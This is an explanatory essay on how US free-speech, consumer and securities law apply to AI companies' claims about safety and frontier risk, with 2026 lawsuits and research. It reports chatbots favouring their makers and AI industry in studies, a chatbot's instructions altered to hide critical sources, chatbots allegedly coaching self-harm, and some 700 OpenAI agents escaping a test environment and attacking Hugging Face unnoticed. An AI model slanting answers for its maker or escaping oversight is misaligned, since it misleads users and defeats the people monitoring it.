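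The Court saw a gift limit as a small restriction on speech, because a donor who gives $1,000 instead of $10,000 still shows support, and the candidate turns the money into words. A spending cap, however, directly reduces how much a speaker can say and how many people hear it. Gifts also carry a greater risk of corruption than spending, because a donor can buy favours from a future officeholder. A candidate who spends his own fortune can't corrupt himself, and an outsider who buys advertisements without consulting the candidate has less to bargain with.

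The law's defenders also argued that caps would make the voices of rich and poor more equal. The Court answered that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". That reasoning is a serious obstacle to the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about drowning out, which is largely about unequal voices.

*Buckley* also upheld the requirement to report donors, because disclosure shows voters which donors a candidate may feel indebted to and helps investigators find illegal gifts. Congress may offer public money to candidates who accept a spending cap, but it can't impose one. Congress has since raised the $1,000 contribution limit and tied it to inflation. In 2014, the Court removed the limit on one donor's total gifts to federal candidates. In June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, it also removed the caps on what parties spend in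 coordination with their candidates, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026).

Candidates face very few penalties for lying. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Federal law made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. They feared that if the government could punish this lie, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects. Two more thought a narrower law might survive, such as one requiring proof that the lie caused specific harm. The four also wrote that the government may restrict lies told to commit fraud or to obtain money or something else of value, such as a job offer.

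An Ohio law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a false statement about a candidate in campaign materials in order to promote or defeat that candidate. A first offender risked six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. In 2010 Congressman Steven Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission about Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group that had accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he voted for the Affordable Care Act. A panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law, but Driehaus dropped the complaint after losing his seat. A federal appeals court rejected his separate defamation claim, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit ends Driehaus's defamation case*.

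The same appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016. Chief Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in honest elections but found five faults in the way it pursued that interest:

- A final ruling could come after the vote, while a preliminary one could damage a campaign before it.
- Nothing screened out frivolous complaints, which some people filed to tie up their opponents in the last days of a race.
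- The law covered trivial lies, even one about a candidate's shoe size.
- It reached businesses that merely carried the message.
- It could hurt speakers who had done nothing wrong and still fail to help the victims of real lies.

Courts had by then also struck down similar laws in Minnesota and Massachusetts.

A company that advertises with its own revenue most resembles a candidate who spends his own fortune, and under *Buckley* the law can't limit that candidate's spending. If the law treated the company exactly like a candidate, the company would also gain a freedom to lie that ordinary advertisers don't have. People who want stricter rules for AI companies therefore need to show how companies differ from candidates.

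### Eight differences

| Point | Candidate | AI company | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Argues mostly about public facts | Holds most of the evidence about its models | Stricter: publish evidence |
| Opponent who replies | A rival with money and a motive | Opponents on policy, few who can check its tests | Stricter for product claims only |
| End date | Election day | None | Looser on spending, mixed on falsehood |
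| Removal by voters | At the next election | Never | Slightly stricter |
| Duties to shareholders | None | Directors owe them legal duties | Slightly stricter: name the speaker |
| Risk of corruption | Donors can buy favours | Little, unless money goes near politicians | Looser for issue advocacy |
| Liability for falsehood | Little beyond defamation | Advertising and securities law | Stricter rules are lawful |
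| Revenue depends on the answer | Rarely | Often | Stricter: name the payer |

Candidates argue mostly about facts that others can look up, such as a vote or a crime rate, so others can correct their false claims. Courts prefer this remedy. The U.S. Courts' summary of *Alvarez* quotes four justices' view that the "remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true". Reporters can check whether someone holds a Medal of Honor. But if Anthropic had published something false about Model 2, its unreleased system, hardly anyone outside the company could have corrected it. This supports requiring companies to publish evidence, but not limiting their spending, which would leave the test results just as private.

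A candidate's rival has a strong incentive to expose a lie. AI companies also have determined opponents on policy, as the two networks' spending in 2026 showed. Voters in the contested races could hear both sides on regulation, but not on whether a particular model was safe. The lack of an informed opponent therefore justifies stricter rules on product claims, but not on opinions about what the law should be.

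Campaign rules depend heavily on election day, and the debate over frontier risk has no such date. A regulator could spend months investigating a company's claim without an election deadline, which removes one of the faults in Ohio's law, although the company might have replaced the model by then. Rival companies and advocacy groups could still file tactical complaints, as political opponents did in Ohio. A spending limit would be harder to justify than it is for candidates, because it would restrict a company's speech permanently rather than only during a campaign.

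Voters can remove a politician who misled them, but not Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, whose decisions about releasing a model may affect more people than most laws do. This is a better reason to regulate what companies do with their models than to regulate what they say. Voters still ultimately control AI law, because companies have to persuade legislators whom voters can remove.

Company directors owe legal duties to shareholders, whereas nobody can sue a senator for neglecting constituents' interests. Listeners should therefore expect a company's statements to protect its value. That incentive may be weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are public benefit corporations whose directors must weigh other interests alongside profit. Shareholders can also sue over statements that mislead investors, which provides some discipline. These differences support clear labelling of company messages but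 few further rules.

The risk of corruption is the most important difference in law, because *Buckley* allowed limits on contributions in order to prevent it. A company that publishes a risk report or advertises against a bill gives nothing to any officeholder. In 1981 the Court struck down a limit that Berkeley, California, had placed on contributions to ballot-measure committees, which have no candidate to corrupt. The difference shrinks as company money gets closer to politicians. AI companies joined other industries in giving millions of dollars to Donald Trump's inauguration, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Advertising can also give a politician reason to be grateful, as Public First Action's advertisement did for Josh Gottheimer.

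US law is already tougher on companies' false statements than on candidates', through consumer protection and securities law. *Alvarez* supports the distinction because it left room to punish lies told for money, and a company that lies about its product usually does so for money. It is less clear whether a company's false statement in a campaign against a bill counts as a lie for money, since the company isn't selling anything to the people who hear it.

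Voters can see from the ballot that a candidate gains a job and power by winning. An AI company's revenue may depend on whether Congress restricts its next model, but viewers can't take that interest into account if the advertisement shows only the name of a group with secret donors, such as Build American AI. A financial interest doesn't make a message false, but knowing who paid helps viewers judge it.

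Most of the reasons to treat companies more strictly than candidates are thus reasons to require disclosure. The strongest reason to treat them less strictly is the low risk of corruption, which is an argument against limits on money. Rules on money would also not cover the most unusual thing that AI companies have and candidates lack.

### The chatbot as an advocacy channel

A candidate who wants to reach a hundred million people has to buy advertising or attract news coverage. Several AI companies own chatbots that together answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, including questions about whether AI is dangerous and whether governments should regulate it. A company that trained its chatbot to favour its own views could spread them without buying an advertisement or naming a payer. Critics would also struggle to reply, because each conversation is private. Newspaper owners have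 long had some of this power, but their editorials are public, so critics can read and quote them.

OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In its rules for its chatbot, Claude, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models behave accordingly. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourably they treated the company.

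Finke and Casper then measured how much each company's models favoured their maker, after adjusting for how favourably each model treated companies in general and how bad each story was. A score of 1 means total favouritism and 0 means none. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were too close to zero to count as favouritism. All the scores are small partly because a usable chatbot could never get near 1, since it would have to praise its maker and condemn every other company in every answer.

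For all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. That could reflect real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The study can't show whether the companies intended the bias, since a model might pick it up from, for example, internal company documents in its training data. But a deliberate bias is easy to add. In 2025 xAI's head of engineering said someone had changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the change after users noticed it.

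A second paper, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), tested for favouritism in questions where it would be harder to spot. In one test, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. They may have read this as a question about Anthropic in particular, but they showed the same bias in a test that ruled out that explanation. In another test, a user considering a less interesting job elsewhere asked for relevant research. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper arguing that people can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

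OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI on these questions, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. Still, Anthropic's models favoured Anthropic in both studies, Google's models favoured Google in neither, and the evidence on OpenAI is mixed.

Both studies mostly tested models outside consumer apps, where companies can add their own instructions. This may matter, because *Relative Bias* (2025) found that Meta's public chatbot answered sensitive questions about Meta differently from other companies' models, while the open version of the underlying model, Llama 4, did not. The test used only ten questions and measured how unusual the answers were, and an unusual answer could be evasion as well as praise.

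Models may also favour the industry as a whole. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for AI jobs and closely matched other jobs. On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11% and the other salaries by 3.5%. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, raised the estimate by about 10%. All 11 models were biased in the same direction, so comparing several chatbots wouldn't reveal the error.

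Chatbots don't seem to be reassuring people about frontier risk on their makers' behalf. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question was 5%, but their answers ranged much more widely, and a worried minority pulled their average up to 16%. Kauk compared developers by region, not individually, so the study could have missed a difference between, say, OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. Someone who consults three chatbots may also mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts.

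No published study seems to have tested whether chatbots favour their makers' positions on AI law. The nearest evidence comes from Finke and Casper, who in one prompt asked models whether a news story was a reason to regulate the company more. In an example they chose for its extreme favouritism, a DeepSeek model replied that an allegation of improper data harvesting gave no valid reason to regulate DeepSeek more. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask several companies' models about bills on which those companies publicly disagree, and see whether the answers split the same way.

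### How persuasive chatbots are

More is known about how much a chatbot can change people's minds when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained a month later. The most effective instruction was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

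Chatbots may be no more persuasive per person than advertising. In a test with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than a 30- to 60-second campaign video, and perhaps slightly worse. That model is old by now, but even a chatbot that only matches a video has the advantage that its owner doesn't have to pay for airtime. Suppose 20 million voters discuss AI regulation with one company's chatbot, and its slant changes the minds of 1% of them. The company would have moved 200,000 voters without appearing in any campaign finance record.

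Most people talk to chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied such conversations. Its 4,088 American participants each talked with one of six companies' models. Most discussed policy proposals, about half of which concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and around 44% of those who did said the conversation had changed their views. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The study found no overall difference between the companies' models.

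This is the best evidence that ordinary chatbots inform people about AI policy instead of serving their makers. But the questions were about matters such as how human-like a chatbot should be, where companies' interests may not differ much. Comparing companies also wouldn't reveal a lean towards the industry that all their chatbots shared. Unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

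Telling users that a chatbot is slanted may not cancel the effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7%, but few participants could identify the promoted books.

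A warning worked better in politics than a "Sponsored" label did in book shopping. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which chatbots were instructed to change participants' political views. A short notice that chatbots can have motives to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in attitudes by about half. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear further difference. The notice explained the danger, while a "Sponsored" label only identifies a product. Shoppers may also mind a sales pitch for a book less than voters mind political manipulation.

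AI companies' chatbots are a strong reason to impose stricter rules on them than on candidates, but campaign rules are the wrong kind. A limit on advertising would not cover a company's chatbot and could make it more important, because the company's critics usually don't have one. It would be more useful to require companies to publish any instructions their chatbots receive about the company or AI policy, and to let outsiders test the versions the public uses. A company could also train its chatbot to mention the conflict of interest. In Betley and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 already mentioned it in 55% of its answers when the job offer came from Anthropic, though the answers still leaned towards Anthropic.

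Governments have regulated channels themselves, not just the money spent on them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. Under the fairness doctrine, which US regulators abandoned in 1987, broadcasters had to present contrasting views on public issues. Reviving that rule for chatbots would let officials decide which views on AI deserve a hearing.

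### The case for leaving companies free to speak

Companies are associations of people, and people don't lose their right to speak when they organise. The Supreme Court took roughly this view in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), on company spending in referendums, and again in *Citizens United*. Many newspapers, unions and advocacy groups are also corporations, so a careless limit on corporate advocacy about AI would silence the Campaign Legal Center along with OpenAI. But people who join an advocacy group usually share its aims, while people join an AI company for many reasons. OpenAI employees objected when the company backed a liability shield in Illinois, so its lobbying didn't represent everyone who worked there.

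Listeners have an interest in hearing companies even when they distrust them, because even a self-interested company's reassurance carries some information, as the earlier example showed. A limit on company speech removes that information, while a rule that identifies the speaker preserves it and helps listeners judge its worth. Listeners' interests therefore count against spending limits and in favour of payer disclosure.

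Companies also know things that the public needs to know. Anthropic revealed Model 2 voluntarily, and a company that risked prosecution for every mistaken sentence in a safety report might publish less. An official who shared David Sacks's view that Anthropic was fear-mongering could also use a broad law against false claims about AI risk to punish a company for a sincere warning. Justice Stephen Breyer raised a similar concern in *Alvarez*, that unpopular speakers may fear selective prosecution.

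## Rules against false or misleading claims about safety

The law is stricter about companies' false statements mainly in commercial speech, which is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale. A company that argues about what the law should be has much the same protection as a newspaper. Companies that talk about frontier risk are often proposing a sale and arguing about the law at the same time.

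### Selling and arguing

In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a condom maker wanted to mail households pamphlets about venereal disease, one of which named its brand only at the end. The Supreme Court classed the pamphlets as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's economic interest, though none of these features would have been enough alone. The Court let the company send the pamphlets because they weren't misleading, but said that a company gains no extra protection for product claims by linking them to a public debate.

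*Kasky v. Nike* was a harder case. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of buying from Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated workers. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers and to the presidents and athletic directors of universities whose teams wore its shoes. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California consumer law, claiming that some of these denials were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation.

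In 2002 the California Supreme Court sided with Kasky by four votes to three. It classed the denials as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers to sell its goods. It also reasoned that Nike could check the facts about its own factories more easily than anyone else, so the threat of a lawsuit was less likely to deter it from making true statements. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented from the dismissal, arguing that Nike's statements probably deserved more protection. The parties settled for $1.5 million, so the ruling still stands in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. It does not bind courts elsewhere.

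Anthropic's August risk report is probably commercial speech under California's test because it gives customers and investors facts about the company's own models. An advertisement that opposes an AI bill without mentioning a product probably isn't. If a blog post argued that a company's safety record makes a new law unnecessary, a court would probably treat the claims about the record as commercial speech and the argument about the law as political speech.

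### Campaigning against a law

Companies have a further protection when they try to influence government. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a public relations firm to turn Pennsylvania's voters and politicians against the trucking industry. The firm put out material through groups that looked independent, hiding the railroads' involvement. The truckers sued under antitrust law, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. It disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law doesn't cover campaigns for legislation. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the same goes for lobbying officials, and lower courts have since applied this Noerr-Pennington immunity to many other kinds of lawsuit. The immunity doesn't cover shams, such as baseless petitions that a company files only to tie up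 a rival.

A company that tells legislators a safety bill would ruin it has little to fear from a lawsuit, even if it exaggerates. Deliberate fraud carries more legal risk. In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies under racketeering law, alleging that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. A newspaper advertisement in January 1954 had promised smokers that the industry would help find out the truth about their health. The companies then publicly denied that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, although their own documents showed that they knew otherwise. A trial judge found them liable in 2006.

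The tobacco companies argued on appeal that they had been contributing to a public controversy. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the ruling. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud and that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine doesn't protect petitions based on deliberate misrepresentation. So a company can be liable for what it says in a public debate about risk if someone can prove that it knew the truth and lied to keep its customers.

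Such proof takes a long time and a lot of documents. The companies didn't publish the court-ordered corrections until November 2017, 18 years after the government sued and 63 years after the first advertisement. The method also works better on claims of fact than on claims of belief. In 1994 seven tobacco chief executives told a congressional committee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Prosecutors never charged them with perjury, probably in part because it is hard to prove that someone is lying about what he believes.

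### The rules in force

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited tests in which the detector was 53% accurate on general text.

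The FTC's first case against a company usually ends in an order to stop, with large fines only if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The law is also aimed at businesses, so a non-profit such as Build American AI may well be outside it.

State consumer laws resemble section 5, but violating them can cost more. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state collect up to $2,500 per violation, and judges may count each misleading leaflet or web page separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Kasky could sue without having lost anything, but in 2004 California's voters limited private suits to people who have lost money or property.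 New York recently widened its law. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the state's attorney general may now also pursue "abusive" acts, which include interfering with a person's understanding of a product.

Under securities law, investors who buy shares under a misleading registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that a sincere opinion in such a filing usually isn't misleading just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors expect an opinion to have some basis, so "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe that catastrophic risk is low" may mislead them if nobody tested the model. The statement wouldn't be misleading merely because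 one employee disagreed, since investors know that experts disagree.

Securities law also limits a company's publicity before a share sale. Until a company files its registration statement, it generally may not offer shares to the public, and regulators may treat publicity that raises investor interest as an offer. After filing, it must make most written offers through the prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders days before the company listed, and Google added the whole interview to its filing, which made Google liable for the contents. A company may keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly released before, which probably covers safety reports, but a company that isn't yet listed can't use this exemption for forecasts.

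Investors often sue over risks that a prospectus left out, and almost never over risks that it overstated, so lawyers tend to list everything. Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies have a legal reason to alarm investors even when, for commercial reasons, they want to reassure customers, and the public can compare the two messages. But securities law doesn't help voters who were misled. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of deceiving investors about the future costs of climate regulation and lost in 2019, because she couldn't show that the statements would have misled a reasonable investor.

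California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the only rules covered here that were written for frontier risk, and both also require companies to publish safety documents. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption therefore doesn't cover a careless claim, even if it was sincere, or a defensible claim that the speaker didn't believe.

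AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't cover a claim that AI won't cause mass unemployment, or a claim about the danger of a rival's model.

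The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, copies the bans and the good-faith exception in California's SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both legislatures had considered harsher versions. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exception among late changes to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original law allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In both states, the bans cover every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

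| Rule | Who can enforce it | Does the company's state of mind matter? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | No | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| California Unfair Competition Law | State and local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | No | Up to $2,500 per violation in government suits, and court orders |
| Securities Act, on registration statements | Investors, and the federal securities regulator | No, for the company itself | Investors' losses |
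| SB 53 | California attorney general only | Yes, through the good-faith exception | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York attorney general only | Yes, through the good-faith exception | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

A single $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face one, and a negligible share for OpenAI. The investigation and bad publicity that come with a case may matter more than the fine. The bans also may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, and these two laws could be prime targets, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A company could also argue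 that a ban on false statements about risk covers political speech. The requirement that a statement be materially false and the good-faith exception would help the states answer that argument, since the law struck down in *Alvarez* had neither.

### The cases of autumn 2026

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, whose report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, describes an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An unnamed source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said it also wants some marketing materials and plans to question the companies' top executives. The FTC hasn't accused either company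 of making a false statement, and neither report includes a response from the companies. The marketing materials and incident records would let the agency compare what the companies advertised with what happened.

Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Reports that nine states sued probably include Florida, which had sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June.

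The eight states challenge OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe and suitable for young people. Some complaints focus on marketing that presented it as safe for children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The states allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users in self-harm. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). His answer defends the product's design more than the claim that it is safe.

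Florida's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida has also investigated a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI has denied that its products are connected to it.

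These nine suits are mainly about harm to individual users, but California's suit of 16 November is about frontier risk itself. In July some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misleadingly assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

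OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Pusateri also listed what the company has done since July, including stronger safeguards and published technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's own assurances were true when it made them. OpenAI has already admitted that it didn't monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

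California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It did not base the case on SB 53, the law written for this subject. Unlike SB 53, the unfair competition law has no good-faith exception and doesn't require the state to show that a statement was about a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The choice suggests that, for now, general consumer law is the stronger tool against false safety claims.

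In all of these cases a court has yet to decide whether OpenAI misled anyone.

### Five statements

A company's advertisement that says "our model is safe" is commercial speech, and its meaning depends on the audience. Parents who read that a chatbot is safe for teenagers will reasonably think it won't coach their child in self-harm, so a court can compare the claim with what the chatbot did. But "safe" has no agreed standard when the claim is about frontier risk, and courts often excuse vague boasts as puffery. The company faces the most legal risk if its own tests had shown a serious danger by the time it made the claim, because the claim then hides something it knew.

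"We follow our safety framework" is the easiest of the five claims to punish because it describes what the company has done, and internal records can prove it false. SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban large developers from making this claim misleadingly, and they separately penalise breaking the framework. But each company writes its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, objects that SB 53 has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standard for how good those commitments must be. This is largely right. A developer can lower its legal risk by promising "appropriate" safeguards where it used to name specific ones, and an attorney general may never hear of a breach unless an employee reports it, though SB 53 protects some employees who do.

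A claim such as "catastrophic risk is below 1%" is a forecast that events will rarely prove wrong. If a company puts the risk from its models at below 1% a year and the true figure is 5%, there is still a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A regulator therefore has to examine the company's internal records. If its safety team's own estimate was 10%, the statement is misleading under any of the rules above. If nobody made an estimate, the claim lacks the reasonable basis that the FTC expects, and in a prospectus it would fail under *Omnicare*. If the team estimated 0.5% by a poor method that it sincerely trusted, the company may be able to rely on the good-faith exception, but only if the method was reasonable. There is no accepted method for such estimates, so almost any careful one might pass.

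Almost no rule against false or misleading claims covers the statement "Regulation will hand the lead to China." It is a political prediction that doesn't describe a product or address catastrophic risk from the speaker's models. A company that says it to Congress also has Noerr-Pennington immunity. Even a false supporting fact, such as a claim that China doesn't regulate AI at all, would be hard to punish unless the speaker was committing fraud. A candidate could say the same thing with the same protection. This seems right, since a regulator who could punish the statement would be judging a political argument.

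A chief executive's warning of extinction is an opinion about the future, and usually about AI in general. Amodei can put the chance of disaster at 25% without contradicting Anthropic's claim that its current models pose low risk, because his figure covers every company's future systems. If he said that one of Anthropic's own models might kill thousands of people, SB 53 would apply, since it covers statements that exaggerate risk as well as those that understate it. He would not violate it if he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds. Someone who agreed with Sacks that such warnings are fear-mongering would have to prove that Amodei doesn't believe them, and the tobacco executives' testimony shows how hard that is.

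Honest warnings can still expose companies to lawsuits. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing more advanced models. Their complaint quotes Amodei's 25% and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The non-profits argue that the executives were right and that the companies went ahead anyway. The suit may fail because the groups' claimed loss is that they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. But it gives AI companies' lawyers a reason to ask executives to talk less about extinction.

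The bans on false or misleading safety claims in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. If OpenAI told the public that its models posed no catastrophic risk, it would have to be able to defend the claim. If the super PAC Leading the Future ran an advertisement making the same claim about every American model, neither ban would apply, even though OpenAI's president is among the group's largest donors. Stricter rules on developers' own statements therefore give them more reason to leave reassuring claims to a super PAC or trade association.

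### When a promise becomes enforceable

On 29 September 2026, major AI companies signed principles for responsible AI development that the White House had organised. The agreement is nonbinding, as NPR reports, so nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring it. But a company that ignores the principles while advertising that it follows them could be sued, because the advertisement makes a factual claim to customers.

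Privacy law offers a precedent. From 2000, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a scheme for handling Europeans' personal data. Although joining was voluntary, the FTC brought dozens of deception cases under Safe Harbor and the scheme that replaced it, many of them against companies that falsely claimed to be members. The scheme's rules were fairly specific, but a pledge to develop AI responsibly is so vague that almost any conduct fits it. When shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational and that publishing it was not a claim that everyone complied.

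Companies make more specific promises when they are under pressure. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Pusateri replied that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Training records could show whether that was true. Under *Kasky*, a California court might well treat the reply as commercial speech, since it is a factual statement about the company's own operations that would reassure customers.

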